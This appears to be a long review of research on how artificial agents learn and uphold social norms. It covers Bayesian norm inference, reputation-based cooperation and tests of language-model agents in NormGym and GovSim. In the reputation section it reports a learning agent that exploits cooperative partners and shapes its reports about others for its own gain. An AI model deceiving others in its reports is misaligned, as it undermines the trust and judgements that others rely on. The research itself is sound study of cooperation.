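In the last experiment, three learners began with no experienced agents to copy. Each sampled norms to try, so it sometimes obeyed a rule that nobody else believed in. The others took this as evidence for the rule and became more likely to try it too, which produced more evidence. Over 300 steps, the three came to agree on several norms.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan list the ten most common norms. They print the frequencies as percentages below 1, but the numbers match fractions of the 13 runs. The counts below, for five of the norms, come from those fractions.

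| Norm that emerged | Runs out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Don't move when the river is more than 60 per cent dirty | 8 |
| If you are an egalitarian, clean the river when it is more than 30 per cent dirty | 8 |
| Don't move while facing east | 6 |
| Don't move while facing west | 4 |
| Don't take apples from another agent's territory | 4 |

Two of these could help the group, while the others only get in its way. The learning process doesn't favour useful norms, because an agent considers only whether others seem to follow a rule, not whether anyone benefits from it. Once the agent believes in the rule, the violation cost discourages it from testing what happens without the rule. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan expect agents to develop better norms if they choose more strategically which rules to follow.

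They also note that pointless rules can stabilize a normative system. The silly rules described earlier did so by revealing who would punish violations, but in this setting nobody punishes.

### Three hundred steps or ten million

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say their agents need orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn norms by trial and error. One of their comparisons is with *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020), which trained 24 agents in a version of the berry world with five colours. Most of those training runs lasted 10 million steps, more than 30,000 times as long as the 300 steps Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents spent watching.

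The two numbers measure different things, however. Köster, McKee and colleagues' agents started out unable to find a berry and had no examples to follow, so they had to learn how the world works and settle on a colour at the same time. The Bayesian agent starts with a reasonably accurate model of the world, which it uses to plan its own moves and predict everyone else's. It sees the whole map and everything the others do, and it is already set up to comply with whatever norms it finds. It uses its 300 steps to choose from a list of 68 candidate norms that includes the right ones.

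The most serious limitation is the list of 68 candidate norms. As Köster, McKee and colleagues point out, no evidence can raise a probability that a Bayesian learner initially set to zero. If the group had a norm that wasn't on the list, the learner would never find it and might explain the behaviour with several false norms instead. Trial-and-error learners have no such list. In a long run, agents that preferred blue or yellow berries gradually came to plant red, the favourite of the largest subgroup. But these learners adjust slowly when circumstances change. In shorter runs, free-riding led them to stop adding to the dominant colour once it filled about 58 per cent of the field.

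The Bayesian agents' fast learning also takes a lot of computation, because at every step a learner has to work out what each of the others would do under each candidate norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest training a neural network to make these inferences faster, and using language models to supply candidate norms or to assess compliance with norms written in plain language.

A fairer test would give both kinds of agent the same model of the world and the same experienced group to watch. The Bayesian agent would probably still learn faster, because it can draw conclusions from others' behaviour without trying the alternatives itself. It also needs no violations to learn from, unlike the classifier of Vinitsky and colleagues, because every act of compliance is further evidence.

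### Other reasons for holding back

An agent that leaves an apple alone may be following a norm, or it may want its neighbour to have the apple. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses Bayesian methods to estimate both what agents want for themselves and how much they care about others, from demonstrations by several groups. Watching the agent when nobody else wants the apple would help to separate the two explanations, since only an altruist would then take it.

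An agent that learns by watching another may mistake a private habit for a norm. Alcaraz reviews methods for identifying norms, which go back to Bayesian work by Cranefield and colleagues, and describes telling one agent's norms from its society's as still partly an open problem. In *Reading the Room*, language models copied other agents' odd habits along with the real norm.

Sometimes the agent being watched can't do what the observer expects. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, using simulated robots that carry a rod or beam together. A helper watches a partner work with a robot that has a hidden fault, such as a joint that turns too slowly, and then takes the partner's place on a new task. If the faulty robot never makes a certain movement, the movement may be impossible or just unnecessary. Because the partner often compensates for the fault,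 the method scores each candidate fault by how well it explains both robots' actions. This made the helper almost as successful as one that knew the fault in advance. The same idea might have helped with the farmer's duty to pay, since a farmer that chases its cleaner and fails to catch it behaves differently from one that never tries.

A larger body of research tries to infer hard limits from demonstrations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines this field as inferring the constraints that experts implicitly obey from records of their behaviour. The basic reasoning is that a ban makes the remaining options more likely to be chosen. Suppose four routes to a goal are equally good, and 20 demonstrators use only three of them. Each demonstrator's choice had a probability of 1/4 if the fourth route is open, and 1/3 if it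 is closed. The observations are therefore (4/3)²⁰, or about 315, times as likely if the fourth route is closed.

This reasoning is harder to apply when demonstrators have different preferences, because a place that one of them dislikes can look forbidden. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, sort the demonstrations into groups with similar preferences and look for constraints that fit every group. They tested the method on a grid where half the demonstrators preferred grass, half preferred rocks and nobody could enter water. Over 50 runs, it found forbidden cells with a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.96. Sorting the demonstrations made little difference in this test, since a version that assumed a single set of preferences scored 0.86 and 0.94.

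The method's remaining errors resemble those of the norm learner. It marked some ordinary cells as forbidden because no demonstrator had any reason to go there. It also tolerates violations less well than the norm learner. It considers only cells that nobody entered, so a single violation would make it miss a norm. It therefore suits walls and physical limits better than rules that people sometimes break.

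Even a correct inference may not apply to another agent. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proved that these methods recover the states from which failure is inevitable, rather than the failures themselves. An observer of a careful driver in a forest learns to avoid the trees and every combination of position and speed from which that driver couldn't stop in time. A car that travels at 10 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. A heavier vehicle that slows down half as quickly needs 20 metres from the same speed, so it could hit a tree even if it stayed within the first car's limits.

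These studies mostly analyse demonstrations after the fact, but agents that share a road or a warehouse have to make inferences while they act. In *Inverse Safety Filtering*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this and tested it on four-legged robots. Each robot has a filter that corrects unsafe actions, and the other robots infer the underlying constraint from the corrected actions. Under certain conditions, their estimates provably converge. The method relies on every robot having such a filter, much as the norm learner relies on everyone following shared norms.

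### When some agents don't want to comply

All of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents had a violation cost. An agent without one could infer the norms equally well and still ignore them. It would find plenty of apples where the others avoided going. Even agents with the cost had only a weak incentive to comply, because a violation cost of 1 only just cancels the value of a forbidden apple.

Violators also make a norm harder for others to learn. Suppose a newcomer watches three agents, each of which chooses once per round between two equally good cells, one of them forbidden. If all three always avoid the forbidden cell, the newcomer's belief that the norm exists passes 0.95 after six rounds. If one agent always steps on it, the odds that the norm exists grow by only 15 per cent per round, and the newcomer needs 43 rounds to pass 0.95. If two agents always step on it, the newcomer's belief falls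 toward zero, even though the third never breaks the norm.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left out sanctions to study how agents learn what the norms are, separately from why they comply. They suggest adding punishment when a designer can't control the motives of everyone in the group. Punishment would give observers further evidence of the norm and selfish agents a reason to follow it, but some agents would again have to give up reward to punish others.

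## Can reputation enforce a norm in place of punishment?

An agent can punish a violator by refusing to help it, without lowering its own payoff. Indirect reciprocity relies on this kind of punishment. An assessment rule determines who is in good standing, and agents help only those who are. The method suits large groups because it doesn't require the same two agents to meet twice.

Researchers usually study indirect reciprocity in the donation game. In each round, a donor meets a recipient and either gives up an amount c to give the recipient a larger benefit b, or refuses and loses nothing. In a single round, the donor does better by refusing. If both agents act as donors to each other at the same time, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

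### Four bits for each rule

*Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) represents an assessment rule as four bits, one for each combination of donor action and kind of partner. A 1 gives the donor a good reputation, and a 0 gives it a bad one. The table shows four of the 16 possible rules.

| Rule | Bits | Refuses a bad partner | Refuses a good partner | Helps a bad partner | Helps a good partner |
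|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | 1001 | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Simple Standing | 1011 | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Image scoring | 0011 | Bad | Bad | Good | Good |
| Shunning | 0001 | Bad | Bad | Bad | Good |

Some papers list the bits in a different order, but Stern Judging is 1001 either way. More complex rules also depend on the donor's previous reputation. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all the rules up to that level of complexity and found eight, known as the leading eight, that can keep a population fully cooperative. Of these, only Stern Judging and Simple Standing ignore the donor's previous reputation (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006, *Stern-Judging*).

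### Why refusing stops paying

Suppose b is 5 and c is 1, and the group uses Stern Judging. Everyone starts with a good reputation, and all agents except agent 1 help good partners and refuse bad ones.

| Round | Donor | Recipient | What the donor does | Donor's new reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 (good) | Refuses and saves 1 | Bad |
| 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 1 (bad) | Refuses, so agent 1 misses 5 | Good |
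| 3 | Agent 1 | Agent 4 (good) | Helps and pays 1 | Good |
| 4 | Agent 5 | Agent 1 (good) | Helps, so agent 1 gets 5 | Good |

Agent 1 saved 1 by refusing agent 2, but missed a benefit of 5 before it could repair its reputation. Agent 3 saved 1 by refusing agent 1 and kept its good reputation, which it would have lost by helping. An agent therefore does better by enforcing the norm than by leaving enforcement to others, so second-order free-riding isn't a problem here.

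Under image scoring, agent 3 would have lost its good reputation by refusing to help agent 1, so it would have done better to help. But if agents help everybody for this reason, violators get help too, and agents can again gain by refusing to help.

*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) calculates that under Stern Judging a good reputation is worth exactly b, the benefit of being helped once. An agent keeps its reputation until it next acts as a donor, and since it is equally likely to be donor or recipient in each of its rounds, it is a recipient once on average before then. An agent that helps a good partner therefore gives up c and gains b on average.

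Errors reduce this return. Suppose a judgement comes out reversed with probability μ, a donor that means to help fails with probability μₑ, and observers mistake a refusal for help with probability ε. Stern Judging is then stable if

b/c > 1 / ((1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε))

If all three error rates are 10 per cent, the benefit has to be more than 1.54 times the cost.

Reputation can replace punishment only where agents can withhold something from a free rider. In Clean Up, a free rider picks apples without anyone's help, so a bad reputation alone would not reduce its harvest. The others would need a way to exclude it from the orchard, or another activity in which it depended on them.

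### Why learners often fail to start

Mutual refusal is also stable under all of these rules, because a good reputation brings no benefit if nobody acts on it. Anastassacos and colleagues say that reputation turns a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, with one good equilibrium and one bad one.

Reinforcement learners start close to the bad outcome, in which agents refuse to help each other. They act at random at first, so they help partners with bad reputations as often as those with good ones. An agent that gives up reward to earn a good reputation therefore gets nothing in return, and it learns not to help before reputations have acquired any value.

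Anastassacos and colleagues tested whether reputation could sustain cooperation among ten agents playing a prisoner's dilemma. The agents used Q-learning, like the DQN agents in Pac-Man, but with a table instead of a neural network. A central observer assigned reputations by Stern Judging. Models in which agents copy successful neighbours predict about 70 per cent cooperation when cooperating gives the other agent five times what the cooperator gives up. The learners cooperated no more than they did under a rule that gave every agent a bad reputation. Even when the benefit was ten times what the cooperator gave up, cooperation reached only about 40 per cent.

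When b was five times c, two remedies helped. One was to seed the group with agents that always help good partners and refuse bad ones. The other was an introspective reward, which mixes an agent's actual payoff with the payoff it would get from playing against a copy of itself.

| Who assigns reputations | Seeded agents | Introspective reward | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central observer | 20% | No | Reliably high |
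| Central observer | None | Yes | Up to 75% |
| Central observer | 5% | Yes | At least 90% |
| The agents | 50% | No | 30% |
| The agents | 50% | Yes | 80% |

A rough calculation shows why 20 per cent was enough. In a group of ten with two seeded agents, a learner meets one of them in two of every nine encounters. Even if all the other learners refuse everyone, a good reputation is worth 5 × 2/9, or 1.11, which is slightly more than the cost of 1. With one seeded agent it would be worth only 0.56.

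The introspective reward encouraged agents to cooperate but didn't specify what the labels meant. Some learned to help partners labelled good, and others to help only those labelled bad. Either habit can sustain cooperation under Stern Judging if everyone shares it, but a group divided between them cooperates less.

Agents that assigned reputations themselves had a harder task, because they got no reward for judging well. When they succeeded, they settled on image scoring about three quarters of the time. Anastassacos and colleagues consider this outcome stable, but half the group were seeded agents that could not switch to helping everybody.

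### Learners that do cooperate

More recent results are more promising. In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) trained 500 Q-learners without seeds or extra rewards. They learned to cooperate under Stern Judging and Simple Standing but ended in mutual defection under the other rules tested, including image scoring. At first in the successful runs, agents that helped only partners with good reputations competed with agents that helped nobody. Once enough agents distinguished between partners, the whole population quickly shifted to cooperation. This shift took fewer such agents under Stern Judging than under Simple Standing.

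Chiva Gil attributes the difference from earlier results to the learning algorithm and to what agents observe. Chiva Gil's agents saw their own reputation as well as their partner's. Anastassacos and colleagues describe agents that saw only their partner's reputation, which would make it hard for an agent to learn that its own good reputation leads others to help it.

Noise in learning can also help agents reach cooperation. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that Q-learners that began by always defecting could reach cooperation under each of the "leading eight" reputation norms. In a separate stag hunt game, learners that updated from smaller batches of experience escaped mutual defection sooner, because chance shifted their estimates more.

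Reputation can also act on what an agent learns from. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 400 agents on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Each agent had one neural network for playing and another for rating its neighbours between 0 and 1. Their method, LR2, replaces an agent's reward r with

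r′ = r·(β + (1 − β)·P)

where P is the agent's average reputation and β sets how much of the reward is independent of it. Suppose β is 0.5 and exploiting a cooperator pays 1.3, while mutual cooperation pays 1. A defector with four cooperative neighbours earns 5.2, but with a reputation of 0 it learns from only 2.6. A cooperator with a reputation of 1 and the same neighbours learns from the full 4.

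With those payoffs and a loss of 0.3 for a cooperator whose partner defects, LR2 agents cooperated in 98 per cent of their choices. Agents that saw reputations but learned from their ordinary reward did not cooperate at all. In a milder dilemma, with a payoff of 1.1 for exploiting a cooperator and a loss of 0.1 for being exploited, these agents reached 95 per cent cooperation. Information alone can therefore sustain cooperation when the temptation is small. For stronger temptations, LR2 adds the consequences of a bad reputation to each agent's learning reward, but an agent's owner could remove that addition.

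In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), reputation affects how agents learn. Agents with a low reputation rely mainly on their own experience, while those with a high reputation give more weight to information from their neighbours.

*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) addresses the underlying difficulty that an act affects the agent's later reward only through a third party's judgement and a future partner's decision. Ordinary algorithms must detect this effect in noisy rewards. The paper's learner instead uses public observations to model how others act and judge, then calculates how a small change in its behaviour would affect its reward through those judgements. In a test with one partner that responded to reputations and one that always defected, it earned 99 per cent of the reference for full cooperation. This fell to 79 per cent when each pair met only once,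 so direct reciprocity accounted for part of the success. LR2 and a standard algorithm gave almost nothing in the main test, whatever the partner's reputation.

### Choosing a rule for a whole population

Someone still has to select the assessment rule. Pacheco and colleagues let rules compete in a simulation of 64 tribes with 64 members each. Members copied successful strategies within their tribe, and when two tribes came into conflict, the loser's rule shifted toward the winner's. Rules could take the donor's previous reputation into account, but the simulation converged on Stern Judging, which ignores it, under every form of conflict tested.

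A designer with only one population can't run such a contest. *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability* (Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos, 2026), a work-in-progress workshop paper, instead trains an agent to choose the rule. This agent governs 100 others, each of which always helps, never helps or helps only good partners. At every step, the governing agent sees a sample of L encounters, including what each donor did and whether the recipient was good or bad, and picks one of the 16 rules. One member of the population may then copy a more successful one or switch strategy at random. The governing agent's reward is the share of encounters in which donors help.

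The governing agent never sees the strategies, and a few encounters reveal little about them. A donor that helps a good partner might help everyone or only good partners, and only its behaviour toward a bad partner would tell the two apart. A donor that refuses to help a bad partner might help only good partners, or it might never help anyone.

Pires and colleagues trained governing agents with PPO for 2 million steps, with L set to 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. They tested each agent for 2,000 steps from each of the 5,151 possible mixtures of the three strategies and measured cooperation over the last 1,000 steps. Cooperation generally rose with L, though not at every step up. With one observation (L = 1), the governing agent did about as badly as one that picked rules at random, and it used the same rule across very different populations. With 1,000 observations, it adapted the rule to the population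 and achieved cooperation from many more starting mixtures.

Even then, it did worse than imposing Stern Judging or image scoring throughout. Additional observations didn't help when most agents either always helped or never did. These agents ignore reputations, so changing the rules for earning one has little effect. Populations also tended to get stuck near universal defection during training, which gave the governing agent long stretches of nearly identical experience and could make it forget what it had learned elsewhere. Training on several populations in parallel reduced this problem.

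The results so far favour a fixed rule over a learned choice, at least when the costs, benefits and error rates stay the same. A harder test would change those conditions during a run. The reward would also need attention, because a governing agent that maximises cooperation may overlook who benefits. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, found that when learners can treat partners differently by group, inequality can emerge even when agents cooperate.

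### Mistakes, disagreements and newcomers

When everyone shares the same record, a single mistake does limited damage. Under Stern Judging, an agent with an undeserved bad reputation can repair it the next time it is a donor, so it misses one benefit on average. The leading eight norms differ in how much error they tolerate. Glynatsi and colleagues found that Stern Judging and Simple Standing tolerate errors up to the same limit, while a rule called Staying remains stable over the widest range of errors. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) proposed a simple form of Staying, which leaves a donor's reputation unchanged whenever the recipient has a bad reputation.

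Mistakes do more harm when agents keep private records. Suppose two observers disagree about agent 1, and agent 3 then refuses to help it. The observer who thinks agent 1 is bad approves of agent 3, and the other disapproves, so they disagree about both agents. Under Stern Judging, they would also have disagreed about agent 3 if it had helped. Simple Standing spreads disagreement more slowly because helping always earns a good reputation. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) describes how such disagreements can split a population into camps that consider each other bad, even though everyone uses the same rule.

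Their remedy is to replace the two labels with a score, for instance from −5 to 5, that rises or falls by one after each observed act. An agent counts as good if its score is at least 0, so one misjudgement no longer ruins a reputation. Four of the leading eight then sustained cooperation well above 75 per cent with 10 per cent of observations wrong.

Agents can also compare their opinions. In the model Pires and colleagues use, one agent adopts another's view in each round of gossip. After as many rounds as there are agents, disagreement falls to about 37 per cent of its original level. A public institution that broadcasts reputations would remove disagreement altogether. According to *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, an institution of the right size and strictness can support at least as much cooperation as Stern Judging does, whatever rule the society uses, provided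 everyone follows its broadcasts. Ren and colleagues found that some pressure toward agreement also helped their agents. But when the temptation to defect was strong, giving agreement as much weight as reward produced the least cooperation.

Newcomers have no record to judge. Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, studied groups in which both partners and observers may lack information about someone's reputation. Geng and colleagues have agents treat an unknown partner as good. This is kind to newcomers, but it weakens the incentive to earn a good reputation, since a defector gets help whenever its partner doesn't recognise it. For learners that already refuse bad partners under image scoring, Geng and colleagues found that helping good ones is stable only if

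γq > c/b

where γ is the discount factor and q is the probability of knowing a partner's reputation. With b at five times c and γ at 0.99, agents must know at least about a fifth of their partners' reputations. Treating newcomers as bad would avoid the loophole, but under Stern Judging nobody could then help them without losing their own good reputation, so newcomers would have to help someone first.

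### Reputation under the four tests

Stern Judging passes the lone-deviator test in theory. In the example with b = 5 and c = 1, an agent that follows the norm averages 2 per round, while one that always refuses ends up with a permanently bad reputation and earns 0. Glynatsi and colleagues proved that any rare departure from the norm earns less than following it, as long as b/c is above the limit given earlier. Their proof assumes a very large population with a shared public record.

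The evidence on continued learning is more mixed. Geng and colleagues proved that cooperation under any of the leading eight is stable for learners with γ > c/b when agents nearly always know their partners' reputations. If a small disturbance changes the learners' estimates, they return to cooperating. But mutual defection is also stable in this way, and the chance variation that lets learners escape it can also end cooperation. In their stag hunt, learners spent more time cooperating than defecting if cooperation was the better response to a partner equally likely to cooperate or defect.

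Whether cooperation survives as members are replaced may depend on how newcomers learn. Lin and colleagues placed single learners among agents with fixed policies that used Stern Judging. With their method, a learner reached 93 to 95 per cent of the reference reward in groups of up to 30, while learners using standard algorithms ended up treating good and bad partners alike. Because the other agents were fixed, the experiments did not test whether the norm would survive after those who already followed it left. Anastassacos and colleagues' seeded agents were also permanent, and a simple further test would be to remove them once the learners cooperated.

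Reputation is most vulnerable to exploitation. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, Lin and colleagues' learner found ways to defect against partners in good standing and collect the highest payoff, even though those partners used Stern Judging. The partners couldn't adapt, and ones that could learn might have found a defence. The same method also trains an agent to choose what it reports about others to increase its own later reward, so it has no incentive to be honest. Some systems respond to false reports by scoring the reliability of agents that report violations. But the stability results for Stern Judging assume that reputations follow the rule apart from random errors, so they don't cover deliberate false reports.

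## Can agents built on language models learn and keep norms?

Most of the agents described so far began training with no knowledge of norms. Agents built on large language models (LLMs) begin with a good deal, because developers train these models on text full of rules, complaints and advice about manners. A program turns such a model into an agent by describing a situation to it, asking for an action, carrying the action out and describing the result. The two questions here are whether such an agent can learn a norm that was absent from its training text, and whether a group of these agents keeps cooperating when cheating earns a higher reward.

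LLM agents usually learn while the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, stay fixed. The agent adapts only to its prompt, the text and images it receives at each step. Among the LLM agents discussed here, researchers trained the weights for a norm in only one case, a small model in the experiments of Li and colleagues. The others worked from prompts alone. Experiments with prompted agents show how a finished model behaves under particular instructions, but they can't show whether cooperation would survive further training on the agents' own rewards, because the weights don't change during the experiment.

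### A newcomer in the café

Normative competence is the ability to infer a community's norms from behaviour and sanctions, and to adjust one's own conduct accordingly. NormGym, Li and colleagues' test of this ability, places a newcomer in a small grid world that represents a café. Five to nine scripted agents also move around the café. They know the norm and follow it, except for one that ignores it so that the newcomer can observe violations. Agents can break the norm, but a red cross visible to everyone then marks the violator for one step.

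Li and colleagues wrote 50 silly rules for the test, in four families.

| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue goes one step left of the counter, then straight back |
| Allocation | 11 | The orange group leaves by the left door, green by the bottom one and blue by the right one |

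The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm while it runs errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. At each step, the model chooses a move and writes down its current guess at the norm. Its memory contains the last ten steps, up to five older steps that involved a sanction, and the latest guess. The final guess then stays fixed for six test episodes, three in the café and three in another layout, such as a library or a post office. In every test, taking the shortest route would break the norm. The newcomer succeeds only if it reaches both goals without violating the norm.

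The newcomer in NormGym can move or wait, but it can't sanction anyone. NormGym therefore tests whether a model can comply with a new norm, but not whether it would help uphold one. Normative competence, as Li and colleagues introduce it, also includes how an agent adjusts its own sanctioning of others.

### Following a norm is easier than finding it

These are the percentages of test episodes that ended in success.

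| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms | All norms, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the norm in its prompt | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human attempts (25 norms) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

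GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about twice as often when its prompt stated the norm, so most of its failures came from lacking information about the norm rather than from failing to follow a norm it had been given. The errands themselves were easy. Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7 per cent of its goals in the café, but in more than a third of episodes it finished its errands and broke the norm on the way. Four smaller open models succeeded in at most 3.3 per cent of episodes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models that Li and colleagues did not test, so these scores don't show the limit of what LLM agents can do.

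Fifty people tried two norms each from a set of 25, an average of four attempts per norm. Li and colleagues counted only the best attempt at each norm, because they wanted to check that people could solve the tests at all. A typical person may do considerably worse than the resulting 88 per cent, so the figure doesn't show that people in general outperform Claude Opus 5.

The networks trained from scratch succeeded in only 8.0 and 12.7 per cent of episodes, which reflects the design of these learners as well as the difficulty of the norms. The simpler network reached all of its goals in the café without penalties for violations and collisions, but only 10.7 per cent of them with the penalties, because it had learned to stand still. It waited on 55 per cent of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes it did nothing else. The networks also observed only their own previous move, so they couldn't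 count how many turns in a row they had been moving, although several norms depend on that count. An agent with a written norm gets this kind of information from the automaton.

### Models learn mostly from their own violations

To see how the models used what they saw, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare each written guess with the true norm and score it from 1 to 7. Thirty people reviewed 300 of these scores and agreed with 70 per cent of them. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking the norm and being penalised for it.

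The guesses improved most after a model's own violations, less after it saw another agent receive a sanction, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents must stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, other agents broke this imaginary rule 173 times without a sanction, but the model gave it up only after receiving a penalty itself. Its short memory doesn't explain this, since the last ten steps alone would have contained about 30 counterexamples.

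Part of the gap may come from how NormGym presents the evidence. Li and colleagues report that the prompts stated in text when the newcomer itself was sanctioned, while sanctions on other agents appeared as crosses in the image. A model that reads text more reliably than images would then learn more from its own sanctions than from those of others. But this can't explain why the models learned so little from other agents' compliance, because the text listed where those agents were.

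Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's Bayesian learner learns from compliance but can't generate candidate norms. An LLM can generate them but is poor at weighing the evidence for them, which makes Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's suggestion of combining the two more attractive.

Like the Bayesian learner, the models inferred norms that did not exist. Claude Opus 5 often wrote four or more rules in its final guess. Of all the rules it wrote, 43 per cent had no basis in the true norm, and another 29 per cent only repeated the instructions. For one queueing norm, it described the queue correctly but added a compulsory exit route and several forbidden areas. NormGym counts such extra rules as failures only if they lead the model to break the true norm or keep it from its goals.

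Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded by copying the other agents. They took eight norms that it had mastered and gave all the scripted agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time with six of the norms. It did worse with the two that forbade using a particular door, and in one of these cases it mistook the pauses for a system of queueing and right of way.

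### Training a small model on norms

Li and colleagues then tried to teach normative competence to Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a model small enough to train cheaply. They used 33 of the norms for training and kept 17 for testing. In each round of reinforcement learning, the model gave four answers to the same prompt, and each answer received the advantage

A_i = r_i − (average reward of the other three answers)

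If only one answer is right and earns a reward of 1, its advantage is 1 and each wrong answer's advantage is −1/3. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The next table shows how well the model handled the 17 new norms in the café after each of four exercises.

| What the model practised | Episodes with success | Share of goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 23.5% |
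| Picking the norm from a list | 3.9% | 33.3% |
| Choosing a permitted action | 2.0% | 43.1% |
| Judging other agents' moves | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Choosing and judging | 13.7% | 44.1% |

The best result, 13.7 per cent, comes to seven successes in 51 episodes, and it is the best of four exercises that Li and colleagues tried. The new norms also resembled the old ones. For example, the model trained with bans on the left and bottom doors and then faced a ban on the right door. Reinforcement learning may not account for all of the improvement, because in three of the four exercises the model had first imitated successful runs by other LLMs. The only exercise without this step, judging other agents' moves, brought no improvement.

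After the combined exercise, the model was right 83.6 per cent of the time about whether a move broke the norm, up from 53.4 per cent, which was barely better than chance. But it still hardly revised its guesses after watching others. It had learned to interpret evidence it was given, but not to work out the norm gradually over 200 steps. A larger model might transfer the skill better, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

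### Five fishers and a lake

NormGym's newcomer never gains by breaking the norm, because reaching a goal earns 10 points and a violation loses 20. In a social dilemma, an agent may know the norm and still have a reason to ignore it. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, an early test of LLM agents in such dilemmas. Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock is gone for good.

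If each agent catches 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and the fish stock recovers fully. If each catches 12, the stock falls to 80 tons in the second month and 40 in the third, which is too little for the agents to catch 60 tons again. Over a year, the first group catches 600 tons and the second 160.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, running each one five times in each of three equivalent worlds: the lake, a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for all 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs. Across all the models, most runs collapsed early, many in the first month. Developers have since replaced these models, so the scores are out of date, but the reasons for failure are still of interest.

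Many of the agents couldn't work out a sustainable catch. When Piatti and colleagues asked the models for one outside the game, none gave a sustainable answer more than 30 per cent of the time, and the models that did better on such questions also kept their resources alive for longer. Adding a sentence to each agent's memory stating the largest catch that everyone could take without shrinking the stock extended survival by four months on average. Piatti and colleagues present this as a form of moral reasoning, asking "what if everybody does that?", but it also meant the agents didn't have to calculate the limit themselves. Conversation also helped, as agents that couldn't talk to each other overused the resource by 22 per cent.

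In another GovSim experiment, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a pattern before a fifth joined, with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53 to 33 per cent, and catches became much less equal. In one of the better runs, the newcomer began with a large catch, but the others persuaded it to take less. They had to rely on persuasion because GovSim had no fines and no way to exclude anyone.

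### Voting on a norm

GovSim's agents know how the fish multiply and could have read about similar games in their training text. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, therefore left both the growth rule and the payoffs out of the prompts. An agent that puts in effort e, between 0 and 1, catches

h = α·e·R

where R is the current stock and α measures how efficient fishing is. If R⁺ is what remains after everyone has fished, the next round starts with

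R⁺ + r·R⁺·(1 − R⁺/K)

where K is the most the lake can hold. With 50 tons left in a lake that holds 100, the stock grows by 5 tons in a harsh environment (r = 0.2) and by 15 in a rich one (r = 0.6). Each agent also eats a fixed amount per round and starves when its savings run out, so it's possible to fish too little as well as too much. Agents can pay to punish one another. At the end of each round, every agent proposes a norm in its own words, the group votes, and the winning text goes into everyone's next prompt.

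Gupta and colleagues tested seven models in groups that began with altruistic beliefs, selfish beliefs or a mixture. Each run lasted up to 50 rounds but ended early if the fish stock collapsed or an agent starved. In the rich environment, groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents often reached round 50, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 groups lasted about 30 rounds whatever their initial beliefs. Some groups of smaller models starved because their initial altruistic norm led them to fish too little. A norm of restraint can therefore be as harmful as greed if the group can't tell how much restraint is needed.

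To find out what kept the groups going, Gupta and colleagues took away the vote, the information about how successful peers behaved, or both.

| What the agents had | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
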